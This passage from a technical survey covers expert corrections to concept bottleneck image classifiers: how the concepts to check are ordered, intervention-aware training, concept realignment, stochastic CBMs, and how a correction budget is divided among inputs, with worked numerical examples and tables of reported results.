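The factor ĉᵢ(1 − ĉᵢ) is largest at 0.5, so the score again multiplies uncertainty about a concept by that concept's effect on the label. The program recomputes the scores after each answer. The checks end when the model is certain enough to label the board, when no remaining concept would change the label probability, or when the budget runs out. On input A with equal prices, the scores are 0.067, 0.059 and 0.013, so the expert checks c₁ first. If c₁ is true, the probability of a positive label rises to 0.921, and the checks would end there if the threshold for labeling were 0.9. If c₁ is false,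 the probability is 0.175 and the expert goes on to c₂, although no further answer can make the label positive again.

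## Models that gain more from each correction

Checking concepts in a good order helps only if the model uses the answers well. Given the same photograph and the same corrected concept, one model may switch to the right species, another may keep its wrong label, and a third may replace a right label with a wrong one. Much of the difference comes from how developers train the label predictor f. Developers also train some newer models with simulated corrections, while others revise the unchecked concepts after each answer.

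### The effect of the training scheme

On CUB, Shin and colleagues found that corrections generally reduced error most in independently trained models. They attribute this to f being trained on true concept values. In the sequential and joint schemes, f instead adapts to the peculiarities of g's predictions. Suppose g rarely gives "striped chest" a value above 0.6, even for birds with obvious stripes. The weights in f will then be fitted to values of about 0.6 for obvious stripes, and an expert's correction to 1 can shift the label prediction too far.

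*Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) reports results for each scheme on CUB. The simulated expert corrected the 28 concept groups in random order. The table shows the percentage of photographs labelled correctly, averaged over five training runs.

| Training scheme | No corrections | A quarter of groups | Half of groups | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60.3 | 80.0 | 92.2 | 99.0 |
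| Sequential | 53.4 | 65.4 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
| Joint, f receives probabilities | 75.0 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| Joint, f receives logits | 78.2 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 95.0 |

Correcting the first quarter of the concept groups raised the independent model's accuracy by almost 20 points and that of the joint model with logits by less than 4. But the joint model with probabilities labelled more birds correctly than the independent model until the expert had corrected about half of the groups, so a large gain per correction can simply reflect low initial accuracy. The sequential model still mislabelled 17% of the birds after the expert had corrected every group. Since the true concepts practically identify the species on CUB, those errors come from f rather than from missing information.

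On SkinCon, corrections raised the error under sequential and joint training, and the jointly trained model had a low error before any correction. Shin and colleagues suspect that the dataset has too few concepts to determine the label, and that leakage made up for this until the corrections overwrote the predicted scores.

Results on the version of CUB with only 22 concepts fit that explanation. The joint model with logits fell from 68.4% to 56.3% after random corrections to half of the groups, and it reached only 65.3% with every group corrected. The independent model rose from 44.8% to 69.5%. The joint model's results varied by about 7 points between training runs, so the size of its drop is uncertain.

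Independent training doesn't guarantee a gain from every correction either. In the MNIST-Add task, a model predicts whether the digits in twelve handwritten images sum to at least 30. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues score it by the area under the ROC curve, which is 100 if the model separates the two answers perfectly. The independent model's score fell from 87.7 to 84.1 after random corrections to a quarter of the digits, then rose to 88.4 once the expert had corrected them all. One likely reason is that a partly corrected input mixes exact zeros and ones with soft predictions, and f's training data contained no such mixtures.

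Developers can avoid that mixture by rounding the concepts to hard values before they reach f. In Shin and colleagues' experiments, models with hard values started with a higher error than models with soft ones. The gap closed much faster when the expert checked the least certain concepts first than when the order was random. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports that, under random corrections, CBMs with hard values start far behind its own models and improve slowly at first. A good intervention policy therefore seems to matter more for hard values than for soft ones.

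### Simulating corrections during training

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives a model no incentive to improve under correction, because training includes no corrections. Their remedy, the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), builds on a design from 2022 called the concept embedding model (CEM). A CEM represents each concept by two vectors, one for the case in which the concept is present and one for the case in which it is absent. It mixes them according to the predicted probability p̂ᵢ:

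vector for concept i = p̂ᵢ · (present vector) + (1 − p̂ᵢ) · (absent vector)

A correction sets p̂ᵢ to 1 or 0, so f receives only one of the two vectors. The network computes both vectors from the photograph, and both can carry information about the photograph beyond the concept. A correction in a CEM leaves much of this leaked information in place, unlike one in a plain CBM, which overwrites it.

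CEMs already went through a simple form of simulated correction, called RandInt, in which the program sets each concept to its true value with a probability of 25% during training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see two weaknesses in it. The penalty for a wrong label is the same however many corrections the model has received, and every concept is equally likely to be corrected, although a sensible expert would not choose at random. An IntCEM training step instead runs as follows:

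1. The program corrects a random selection of concept groups, each with a probability of 25%.
2. It draws a number T of further corrections, between 1 and a maximum that grows from 2 to 6 as training proceeds.
3. A small network, the learned policy, takes the current concept vectors and a list of the concepts already corrected, and gives each concept a probability of being next. The program draws one, corrects it from the dataset and repeats this until it has made T corrections.
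4. The program computes the loss and adjusts the whole model, including the policy.

The loss has three parts. One is the usual penalty for wrong concepts. Another is the penalty for wrong labels, which compares the prediction before the T corrections with the prediction after them:

label loss = (loss before + γᵀ · loss after) / (1 + γᵀ)

The factor γ is 1.1 in most of the experiments. The later prediction carries 52% of the weight with one correction and 64% with six, so mistakes are penalized more heavily after more corrections. The third part trains the policy to imitate Skyline, the unrealistic policy from the CooP experiments that uses the true label to find the most helpful concept. Training can use Skyline because its data include the true labels. The program also samples concepts in a way that lets the label loss adjust the policy directly, so the policy learns from the effect of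 its choices as well as by imitation.

Before any correction, IntCEM labelled 78.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 79.0% for a CEM trained with RandInt. With groups corrected in random order, IntCEM reached 88.5% after a quarter of the groups and 96.1% after half, while the CEM reached 84.1% and 89.7%. Once every group had been corrected, and the order no longer mattered, IntCEM still led, 99.9% to 96.8%. On the 22-concept version, the two models were within a point of each other after a quarter of the groups, but IntCEM led by 5 points once the expert had corrected them all.

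### How good is IntCEM's learned policy?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected the same trained IntCEMs in several orders to judge the learned policy separately. The imitation learner in the table below is a network they trained to copy Skyline after the IntCEM was finished, rather than alongside it. CelebA contains celebrity photographs in 256 classes. Eight facial attributes define the classes, but the model receives only six of them as concepts. All figures are for corrections to a quarter of the groups. The two MNIST rows give the area under the ROC curve, and the others give accuracy in percent.

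| Task | Random | UCP | CooP | Imitation learner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 88.5 | 93.4 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 94.1 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | 78.3 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 79.1 | 81.7 |
| CelebA | 42.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 48.5 | 47.6 |
| MNIST-Add | 93.8 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.8 |
| MNIST-Add, 8 of 12 digits annotated | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 90.2 | 91.7 |

According to the paper's main text, the learned policy equals or beats CooP. The appendix figures support this on the two digit tasks but not on CelebA, where CooP was 3 points ahead. On CUB, CooP's lead of 94.68% to 94.10% is small compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.49 points), and the two were nearly equal at half of the groups. UCP, which needs no training, also beat the learned policy on CelebA and on the 22-concept version of CUB. The learned policy clearly beat random order on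 all five tasks and needed about 40% less computing time per query than CooP on CUB, but UCP was just as fast.

Learning the policy alongside the model could still help by exposing the model to better-chosen corrections. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a version of IntCEM on random corrections only. When the expert also corrected in random order at test time, this version and the full IntCEM differed by no more than 0.2 points on four of the five tasks after a quarter of the groups had been corrected. On CelebA, the full IntCEM scored 42.3% and the version without a learned policy scored 33.5%. On most of these tasks, then, the model's better response to corrections seems to come from training on corrections, whether or not they are well chosen.

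The method also depends on the concept vectors. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied the same loss to plain joint CBMs on the 22-concept version of CUB. It did not help when f received probabilities. When f received logits, it helped only after many corrections, and the results varied a lot between runs. Their explanation is that a correction replaces a single number with a fixed value, so the label loss can no longer adjust g through it. In a CEM, the present and absent vectors still come from the photograph after a correction, so the loss can keep improving them.

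### Realigning the other concepts after an answer

Even a model trained this way keeps its old predictions for the concepts the expert hasn't checked. White wings and a white belly often occur together, so an expert who confirms white wings also provides evidence about the belly. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network between g and f that uses this evidence to update the unchecked predictions.

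After each correction, the realignment network receives the list of concept values, with true values for the checked concepts and the original predictions for the rest. It returns new values for the unchecked concepts and leaves the expert's answers unchanged. The updated list goes to f, and UCP uses it to choose the next concept to check. For example, once confirming white wings has made a white belly nearly certain, UCP ranks the belly lower and the expert can check another concept instead.

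Singhi and colleagues train the network on simulated sequences of corrections. A program corrects one concept at a time in UCP order until all are corrected, and the loss is the difference between the network's output and the true concepts, averaged over all the steps. This training requires only the concept annotations already used to train a CBM, and g and f can stay frozen.

On CUB, a sequentially trained CBM reached 93.9% accuracy with every concept group corrected. It reached about the same accuracy after 16 groups with realignment and after about 24 without it. On AwA2, the animal dataset, realignment cut the number of corrections needed to reach 98% accuracy from 19 to 12. Both are reductions of roughly a third. The paper's headline reduction of over 70% is for the error in the predicted concepts on AwA2, which fell to a tenth of its original value after about 16 corrections instead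 of more than 60. The reduction is smaller for an expert who only wants the right label, presumably because f can often predict the label correctly while some concepts are still wrong. On CelebA, which has few concepts and noisy annotations, realignment helped only a little.

Part of the saving depends on UCP also using the realigned predictions. When it kept using the original predictions and only f received the realigned ones, accuracy rose much more slowly with each correction. The network also adapts to the policy it was trained with. Under random corrections, a network trained on UCP sequences did worse than one trained on random sequences, so changing the policy in deployment may require retraining. Giving the network a memory of the order in which the answers arrived helped little.

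Realignment changed the result on CUB less than the choice of training scheme did. Singhi and colleagues summarise each accuracy curve by the area under it, without averaging. Realignment raised the area for the sequential CBM from 2,461 to 2,511, while an independently trained CBM scored 2,653 without realignment and 2,678 with it. With realignment, IntCEM needed 11 corrections instead of 20 to reduce its concept error from 0.5 to 0.1, though the gain in label accuracy was smaller.

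The relations between concepts can also come from a hierarchy. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program lowers the activation of a concept that contributed to a wrong label and is absent from the image, and the change spreads to related concepts in the hierarchy. This corrected the labels of 19% more of the misclassified images than in a label-free CBM, a model that obtains its concepts without human annotators. Giving the label-free CBM relations from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, did not measurably help, because few of the model's concepts appear in WordNet.

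### Spreading an answer through a joint distribution

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) makes the relations between concepts explicit, whereas a realignment network leaves them implicit. For each input, a stochastic CBM predicts a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits, with a mean μ for each logit and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each logit, and the other entries measure how strongly two logits vary together. To predict a label, the model draws logits from this distribution, turns them into zeros and ones, passes these to f and averages the results over many draws.

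Let S be the checked concepts and U the unchecked ones, and let η′ be the logits that the value-setting rule assigns to the expert's answers. The standard formula for a conditional normal distribution gives the new mean and covariance of the unchecked logits:

new μ_U = μ_U + Σ_US · Σ_SS⁻¹ · (η′ − μ_S)

new Σ_UU = Σ_UU − Σ_US · Σ_SS⁻¹ · Σ_SU

Vandenhirtz and colleagues give the example of a yellow warbler whose primary colour the model gets wrong. Correcting the colour to yellow should also make a yellow crown more likely. With one checked and one unchecked concept, the mean logit of the unchecked concept changes by the difference between the assigned and predicted logits of the checked concept, multiplied by the covariance of the two concepts' logits and divided by the variance of the checked concept's logit.

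Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predicted logit is −1 for a yellow primary colour and −0.5 for a yellow crown, which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 38%. Both logits have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.5. The expert answers that the primary colour is yellow, and the value-setting rule assigns a logit of 2. The crown's logit moves to

−0.5 + (1.5 / 2) · (2 − (−1)) = 1.75,

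which corresponds to 85%. Its variance falls from 2 to 0.875, because the answer has also made the crown less uncertain. In a plain CBM, the crown would have stayed at 38%.

Here, unlike in a plain CBM, the logit assigned by the value-setting rule only determines how far the other concepts move, because f receives the expert's answer as an exact 0 or 1. Vandenhirtz and colleagues require this logit to make the expert's answer at least as likely as the model's own prediction did, without being so extreme that it overwhelms the predictions for the other concepts.

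Hoffmann and colleagues describe four rules for choosing the logit:

- The empirical percentile rule, familiar from the 2020 experiments, assigns the 95th or 5th percentile of the training predictions.
- The simple percentile rule assigns a probability of 0.95 or 0.05.
- The hard rule assigns a probability just short of 1 or just above 0.
- The confidence region rule finds the logits that make the expert's answers most likely, but searches only among values that are plausible under the predicted distribution and lie in the direction of the answers.

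For a single concept, the last rule moves the logit by a fixed number of standard deviations, 1.96 for a 95% confidence region. With several concepts, the region also depends on their correlations.

The table shows the four rules applied to the example, with 2 as the 95th percentile logit and 0.999 as the probability for the hard rule. In the second case, the model already predicts with high confidence that the bird is yellow, with a logit of 3, and the expert confirms it. The crown starts at 38% in both cases.

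| Value-setting rule | Crown after correcting a logit of −1 | Crown after confirming a logit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical percentile | 85% | 22% |
| Simple percentile | 92% | 37% |
| Hard | 99.6% | 92% |
| Confidence region | 83% | 83% |

The empirical percentile rule fails in the second case. Because the model's own logit of 3 is higher than the assigned value of 2, a "yes" from the expert counts as evidence against yellow, and the crown becomes less likely. The hard rule gets the direction right, but in the first case it almost erases the original prediction for the crown. The confidence region rule avoids both problems.

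On real data, no rule is best in every case. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests on CUB, the hard rule usually gave the best or nearly the best labels, while the confidence region rule often gave more accurate concepts. Wrong-way shifts may also partly explain why the percentile rule did so badly in the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with interventions. Another likely reason is that the training used the hard rule.

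The covariance matrix can be the same for every input or differ between inputs. A shared matrix lets users inspect the relations between all 112 bird concepts in one place. A matrix for each input is more flexible, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend it by default. Either way, the normal distribution captures only linear relations between logits. They consider this limit useful in practice because it reduces overfitting. Using a normal distribution is also faster than an earlier design that predicted each concept from the ones before it.

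*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* extends the method to concept sets that leave out information the label depends on. The model adds unlabelled units, called residual units, alongside the concepts. In most models with such units, a correction leaves them unchanged, so they can keep supporting the old label. Here they share a joint normal distribution with the concepts, so the conditioning formula updates them too. Training also penalises wrong labels predicted after all the concepts are corrected and the residual units are updated. The paper reports more accurate labels than competing models on datasets with missing concepts, and corrections that remain effective. The method works only if the residual units are related to the concepts without duplicating them, because unrelated units would not respond to a correction and duplicates would add no information.

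### Adding the mechanism to an existing model

Training a stochastic CBM from scratch requires the original data and a lot of computing time. The post-hoc version by Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) keeps an existing CBM frozen, uses its predictions as the means, and trains only a small module that predicts the covariance. Training took about 12 minutes on CUB, compared with more than two hours for a full stochastic CBM. When the expert checked the least certain concepts first, the normalised area under the accuracy curve was 0.968 for the post-hoc model, 0.967 for the full stochastic model with a shared covariance matrix, and 0.955 for the plain CBM.

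The full stochastic model improved faster than the post-hoc one over the first few corrections, a difference that the areas under the curve don't show. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that most experts are likely to make only a few corrections. Training the covariance module with simulated corrections raised the area to 0.970, but it took almost four hours, about twice as long as training the original CBM. All of these results come from CUB.

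Switching the module off restores the original CBM's predictions exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues see this as an advantage in medicine, where a regulator may already have approved the original model and retraining might not be allowed.

In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) present a method for intervening on concepts in an already trained neural network that has no concept layer. The method needs only a small validation set with concept labels, which can come from a vision-language model instead of human annotators. The researchers also define a measure of how effective interventions are and fine-tune the network to increase it. On chest X-rays, interventions were more effective on the fine-tuned networks than on CBMs.

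### When a wrong answer spreads

All of these methods make the model rely more on the expert, which is harmful when the expert is wrong. Suppose the bird in the earlier example isn't yellow but the expert says it is. A plain CBM then has one wrong concept, while a stochastic CBM also raises the probability of a yellow crown from 38% to 85%, so one mistake produces two wrong concepts that support each other. Realignment carries the same risk because the network keeps the expert's answer fixed and fits the other concepts to it.

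IntCEM doesn't revise other concepts, but its training assumes that every intervention is correct. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong answers on CUB and CelebA, its accuracy fell sharply after just a few. It fell further when the learned policy selected the concepts, probably because the policy picks those whose values most affect the label. Ordinary CEMs lost somewhat less accuracy from wrong answers in earlier tests. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports the same pattern among other concept-based models, where those that gained more from correct interventions also lost more from incorrect ones.

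A correct answer can also spread errors if the input is unusual. Shin and colleagues note that most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. If an expert confirms another feature typical of the species, a model that has learned the usual combination will raise its predicted probability of black underparts, even for a bird with white ones. Tests on CUB miss this problem because majority voting labels every black tern as having black underparts, and both the simulated expert's answers and the accuracy figures are based on those labels. The savings measured on CUB may therefore be larger than those an expert would see on cases that vary within a class.

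## Dividing a correction budget among inputs

Most of the experiments described so far correct the same number of concepts on every input. This is easy to run and plot, but the expert checks as many concepts on a photograph where the model's predictions are correct as on one where they are badly wrong. An expert with many inputs could move checks from the easy ones to the hard ones.

### Equal allocation and a shared budget

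In 2023, Shin and colleagues compared equal allocation ("single" intervention), in which every input gets the same number of checks, with a budget shared across the whole set ("batch" intervention). They suggest equal allocation for online systems, where experts have to get through as many cases as possible, and a shared budget for cases that are available all at once. They expect sharing to help most when most cases are easy for the model and a few are hard.

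To allocate a shared budget, a program scores every concept on every input, and the expert makes corrections in the order of a single ranking. On the CUB test set of 5,794 photographs, an average of 12 corrections per photograph totals 69,528. Equal allocation gives each photograph 12 corrections. At the other extreme, the same total would be enough to correct all 112 concepts in 620 photographs and none in the remaining 5,174.

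A shared budget can always be divided equally among inputs, so an expert who knew exactly which corrections would help could never do worse with a shared budget than with equal allocation. A real policy has to rely on its scores. To divide a budget among photographs, those scores must be comparable across photographs, whereas ranking the concepts in one photograph only requires scores that are comparable within it. For example, a score of 0.3 has to mean roughly the same thing in a sharp photograph as in a blurred one.

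On CUB, the scores were good enough to guide the division of a shared correction budget among photographs. At the same average number of corrections per photograph, a shared budget did as well as or better than equal allocation for nearly every score. The same was true when the simulated expert answered by concept group and the program averaged the scores within each group. Shin and colleagues made this comparison only on CUB and show the results as curves without quantifying the advantage, so the results are much better evidence that a shared budget helps than of how much it helps.

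The exception was CCTP, which multiplies each predicted concept value by the derivative of the label outputs. With CCTP, the two ways of dividing the budget gave much the same result. The label predictor f in these bird models is linear, so the derivative is simply the weight wᵢⱼ that connects concept i to species j, and the score becomes

sᵢ = ĉᵢ · Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ|.

The sum of weights is the same for every photograph, and only ĉᵢ varies. It is highest where the model is most confident that the concept is present, which is a weak indicator of whether the photograph is hard.

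Evaluations that correct concepts at random, as in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, cannot show this advantage because they do not direct more corrections to the harder photographs.

### Three inputs and three checks

The small invented model from the section on choosing concepts shows how a shared budget works. Its label predictor is

f = sigmoid(4c₁ + 2c₂ + 0.5c₃ − 3).

Suppose there are now three inputs and enough time for three checks. The program computes all the ECTP scores once, before the expert answers anything.

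| Input | Predicted concepts | Label probability | ECTP, c₁ | ECTP, c₂ | ECTP, c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.886 | 0.141 | 0.062 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.327 | 0.110 | 0.008 |
| C | 0.99, 0.95, 0.5 | 0.957 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

Equal allocation gives each input one check, and the expert checks c₁ every time. With a shared budget, the expert checks c₁ on B (score 0.327), then c₁ on A (0.141), then c₂ on B (0.110). Input C gets no check because its best score is 0.016.

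Equal allocation does slightly better here. In this model c₁ alone decides whether the label is positive, so checking it on all three inputs settles all three labels. The shared budget settles A and B but leaves a 1% chance that C's label is wrong. Its third check is wasted on c₂ for B, which cannot change B's label once the expert has answered c₁. ECTP counts any change in the label probability, even one that does not cross 0.5. Recomputing the scores after each answer would not move the third check to C either, because c₂ on A or B would still score about 0.05 or more.

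A shared budget helps when hard inputs are rare. With one input like B and nine like C, the expected number of wrong labels is 0.5 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.59 if the model's probabilities are right. A single check of c₁ on B reduces this to 0.09, whereas equal allocation cannot check B without also checking the nine inputs that hardly need it.

Other scores would divide the three checks differently. CCTP gives 3.96 to c₁ on C, 3.6 to c₁ on A and 2.0 to c₁ on B, with c₂ on C next at 1.9. A shared budget under CCTP therefore selects the same three checks as equal allocation, with B, the hardest input, checked last. UCP does not determine which three predictions to check, because five of the nine are at 0.5 and tie for first place.

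### Abstaining first and checking afterwards

A model that has to label every input will make many of its mistakes where its predictions are least certain. It can avoid some of these mistakes by abstention, which means leaving uncertain inputs to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs the model labels, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) uses abstention to choose which inputs an expert should review, then divides a shared budget among only those inputs.

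For a label with two values, the user sets a threshold τ between 0 and 0.5. The model predicts the negative label if the probability of a positive one is below τ, predicts the positive label if it is above 1 − τ, and abstains otherwise. If the label probabilities are calibrated, selective accuracy (the accuracy on inputs the model labels) is at least 1 − τ, or 90% when τ = 0.1.

That guarantee depends on honest label probabilities, and a plain CBM tends to spoil them by feeding soft concept values into an f that developers trained on zeros and ones. Joren and colleagues instead run f on every possible combination of true and false concepts and average the results, weighting each combination by its probability:

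f(q) = Σ_c f(c) · Πₖ qₖ^cₖ (1 − qₖ)^(1 − cₖ)

Here qₖ is the predicted probability of concept k and c runs over all combinations. They call this uncertainty propagation. On input A, it lowers the label probability from 0.886 to 0.820 because it gives full weight to the 10% chance that c₁ is false. With τ = 0.15, the plain model would label input A, but the safeguarded model would abstain.

The number of combinations grows from eight for three concepts to 131,072 for 17, and for larger sets the program can average over a random sample. The formula also assumes that the concepts are independent of one another for a given input, an assumption that Stochastic CBMs drop.

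The program then scores every unchecked concept on every input on which the model abstained. The score is

gain(i, k) = qᵢₖ(1 − qᵢₖ) · [f(qᵢ with concept k true) − f(qᵢ with concept k false)]².

This is the variance of the label probability that the expert's answer would produce, so it is large if the answer is hard to predict and would change the label probability a lot. The difference is squared. The paper's second, captioned version of the formula omits the square, but only the squared form is a variance. Skirzyński and colleagues use the absolute difference instead in their rule for Sudoku boards. Squaring favours concepts with a large effect. On input A, it gives c₁ a score of 0.040 and c₂ 0.009, while the absolute difference would give 0.060 and 0.047.

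A greedy procedure allocates the budget by selecting the input-concept pair with the highest gain, deducting the cost of checking that concept, and repeating until the budget runs out. It computes all the gains before anyone answers, so people can work through the list whenever they have time. Cost affects how quickly the budget shrinks but not the order of selection, so a concept that costs ten times as much as another still comes first if its gain is slightly higher.

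With τ = 0.15, the model labels input C (probability 0.946) and abstains on A (0.820) and B (0.530). The three highest gains come from checking c₁ on B (0.114), c₁ on A (0.040) and c₂ on B (0.013), the same three checks that ECTP chose. If c₁ is true for A, A's probability rises to 0.887 and the model labels it. If c₁ is false, the probability drops to 0.219 and the model still abstains.

An answer can also reduce coverage, as it does for input B. If the expert finds c₁ true, the probability rises to 0.868, which is enough for a label. If the expert then finds c₂ false, the probability falls to 0.774 and the model abstains again. Coverage sometimes falls in Joren and colleagues' results too, although they write that confirmation will in principle always improve it. On one of their bird tasks, with τ = 0.1, coverage was 100% with budgets of 10% and 20% but 92.7% with a budget of 50%.

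They tested the method on six tasks, each with a two-valued label:

- The warbler and flycatcher tasks use CUB and its 112 concepts, and the model says whether a bird belongs to the named type.
- The melanoma and skin cancer tasks use Derm7pt, a collection of skin images whose seven clinical annotations the team split into 17 yes-or-no concepts.
- Two synthetic tasks have three concepts each, with less or more random noise in the concept labels.

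The baseline is a CBM with the same g and f but without uncertainty propagation. The table shows coverage in percent at τ = 0.1. The last two columns use a budget of 20%, which controls how many examples people review.

| Task | Baseline, no checks | Safeguard, no checks | Baseline, random checks | Safeguard, highest-gain checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 74.0 | 87.3 | 89.3 | 100 |
| Flycatcher | 44.2 | 36.5 | 46.2 | 100 |
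| Melanoma | 0 | 14.3 | 8.6 | 72.9 |
| Skin cancer | 0 | 36.6 | 15.9 | 39.0 |
| Synthetic, less noise | 32.3 | 32.3 | 33.9 | 44.7 |
| Synthetic, more noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 |

The full method covers the most inputs on all six tasks at this threshold, and does so by a wide margin on melanoma. It does worse than the baseline with random checks at some other settings. At τ = 0.05, it labels none of the skin cancer images, while the baseline labels 6.1% of them. With a budget of 50% and τ = 0.1, it covers 92.7% of the warbler images, compared with 93.3% for the baseline. The test sets also seem to be very small. All the flycatcher figures are multiples of 1/52 and all the melanoma figures are multiples of 1/70, so a single image probably changes coverage by one to two points.

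The last two columns differ both in how the model handles uncertainty and in how the program chooses the checks. Joren and colleagues separate these two effects for flycatchers at τ = 0.05. With a budget of 20%, coverage was 46.2% for the baseline with random checks, 63.5% for the safeguard with random checks and 84.6% for the safeguard with the highest-gain checks. Choosing the highest-gain checks instead of random ones therefore added about 21 points on that task. None of these experiments gives every input the same number of highest-gain checks, so they measure the benefit of choosing the pairs well but not the benefit of sharing the budget among inputs, which the 2023 CUB comparison measures.

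Some uncertain inputs stay uncertain whatever the expert answers. Even after people had verified every concept in the 2026 Sudoku test, three of Skirzyński and colleagues' four models still abstained on 38% to 49% of the boards they had deferred, because f's predictions remained uncertain for boards that broke only a few rules. A policy that counts only uncertainty about the concepts would keep requesting corrections for such boards. The gain score partly avoids this because it falls to zero for a concept that cannot change the label probability, but it cannot identify when a whole series of answers will fall short of the threshold.

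### Correcting only the hard inputs

Another way to divide a correction budget is to sort the inputs into easy and hard before scoring any concepts. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) produces such a sorting as a by-product of its method for explaining an ordinary neural network. The method replaces the network piece by piece with small models, called "experts", that use logical rules to predict the label from concepts.

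In the first round, a selector uses each image's concept values to determine whether the first small model should handle it. The remaining images go to a residual network, which learns whatever the small model could not reproduce. The next round repeats the procedure on those images with a new selector and small model. Ghosh and colleagues stop once the small models cover at least 90% of the images or the residual network's accuracy falls below 70%. They used six small models for CUB.

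Each round leaves harder images than the one before. The residual network's accuracy falls from round to round, and the original network also does badly on the images that remain at the end. Ghosh and colleagues therefore treated the images that went to the last two small models as hard and corrected only those. They chose the concepts that the label predictor weighted most heavily and took the true values from the dataset. On CUB, with a vision transformer as the original network, correcting 20 concepts raised accuracy from 91% to 96%.

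The starting figure of 91% equals the accuracy of all six small models together, so the gain probably refers to every image they cover. If so, corrections to the last two groups alone removed more than half of all wrong labels, which would be strong evidence that mistakes cluster in inputs that a program can identify in advance. However, the experiment lacks a comparison in which the same number of corrections is spread evenly. The rival models could not be included because they cannot estimate which images are hard.

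An expert cannot use this method on the hardest images. The final residual network handles these, and it predicts the label directly from image features, so there are no concepts to correct. For the vision transformer on CUB, they made up about 5% of the test images.

### Cases that arrive one at a time

A clinic that decides each case as it arrives cannot rank it against later ones. But sharing a budget across cases is equivalent to setting a cut-off score and having the expert check everything above it and nothing below. In the three-input example, any cut-off between 0.062 and 0.110 produces the same three checks as the ranking. A clinic could find the cut-off that would have used up its budget on last month's cases and apply it to new ones.

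With this shortcut, the total number of checks is no longer fixed. At a cut-off of 0.1, three inputs like B would take six checks, twice the budget, and three inputs like C would take none. A clinic could adjust the cut-off during the day, but it would then treat similar patients differently in the morning and the afternoon. This follows from the arithmetic of ranking, but no experiment seems to have compared such a cut-off with a true shared budget on a CBM.

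A model can also learn when to ask. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a concept predictor with one extra output for each concept, which means "ask a person". The training penalises a wrong concept by 1. Asking costs λ, plus 1 if the person's answer is wrong. The best rule under this penalty is to ask about a concept whenever

P(model is wrong) > λ + P(person is wrong).

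The rule treats each input separately, so it works for cases that arrive one at a time, and it still assigns more corrections to hard inputs than to easy ones. In one CUB example, with λ = 0.1, it selected 5 of the 112 concepts for a person to answer about a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow. Grass covered part of the bird's underparts, and its back was hardly visible. Without the five answers, the model would have predicted the wrong species.

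λ is a price per question and does not fix the number of questions. Someone still has to find the value of λ that leads to an affordable workload. The model can also hand over the label itself, and raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of birds that it labelled without help from about 75% to 89%.

The penalty counts mistakes in all concepts equally, whether or not they affect the label. Applied to the three inputs with λ = 0.2 and a person who is never wrong, the rule would select c₂ and c₃ on A, all three concepts on B and c₃ on C. Three of these six questions are about c₃, which hardly affects the label. The rule would not select c₁ on A, the only concept that could change A's label. Pugnana and colleagues train the concept and label predictors separately in their main experiments, so the concept predictors get no information from the label about which questions are worth asking.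 On CUB, with simulated people who sometimes erred, asking about concepts gave no advantage over asking only about the label.

Both the cut-off and the learned rule are based on how sure the model is. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a system that looks for inputs resembling past mistakes. The system stores an internal encoding of each input for which the model got both the label and too many of the concepts wrong. If enough stored mistakes lie within a set distance of a new input, the system flags it for a person to inspect. Developers choose the distance using earlier data, so the system can decide whether to flag each input as it arrives. The system also stores every new mistake that a person finds.

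The same memory allows the system to reuse a stored correction on a similar input without asking anyone. Most of the inputs it selected this way were ones the uncorrected model had got wrong. The model had labelled only 5.0% of the selected bird images correctly, and reusing corrections raised this to 88.7%. On two tasks with handwritten digits, the uncorrected model had labelled between 20% and 23% of the selected images correctly.

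The system also missed most of the mistakes. Accuracy on all the bird images rose only from 64.8% to 69.1%, which implies that the system selected about 5% of the images and found about one in seven of the wrong labels. It missed so many partly because the distance threshold has to be strict, since reusing a correction on the wrong image does harm. Steinmann and colleagues tune the threshold separately for finding mistakes, and a system that only requests human corrections could flag more images.

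### Confident mistakes

Under a shared budget based on uncertainty, no one checks input C. If c₁ is false on C, the model has assigned 99% probability to a false concept, and C's label is wrong. With equal allocation, someone would have caught the mistake. Abstention also misses it, because the model labels C instead of abstaining and the gain procedure leaves C out.

How much this matters depends on calibration. Suppose concepts to which the model gives a probability of 0.99 are actually false one time in ten. Weighting the two answers by their real frequencies would raise the ECTP score of c₁ on C from 0.016 to about 0.161, ahead of c₁ on A. The expert should then check c₁ on C second, but it ranks fifth of the nine under the reported probabilities.

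Equal allocation offers only limited protection against confident mistakes. It let the expert catch the mistake on C because the model has three concepts and one of them largely determines the label. With 112 concepts and two or three checks per photograph, the expert would check the concepts with the highest scores and miss most confident mistakes under either allocation.

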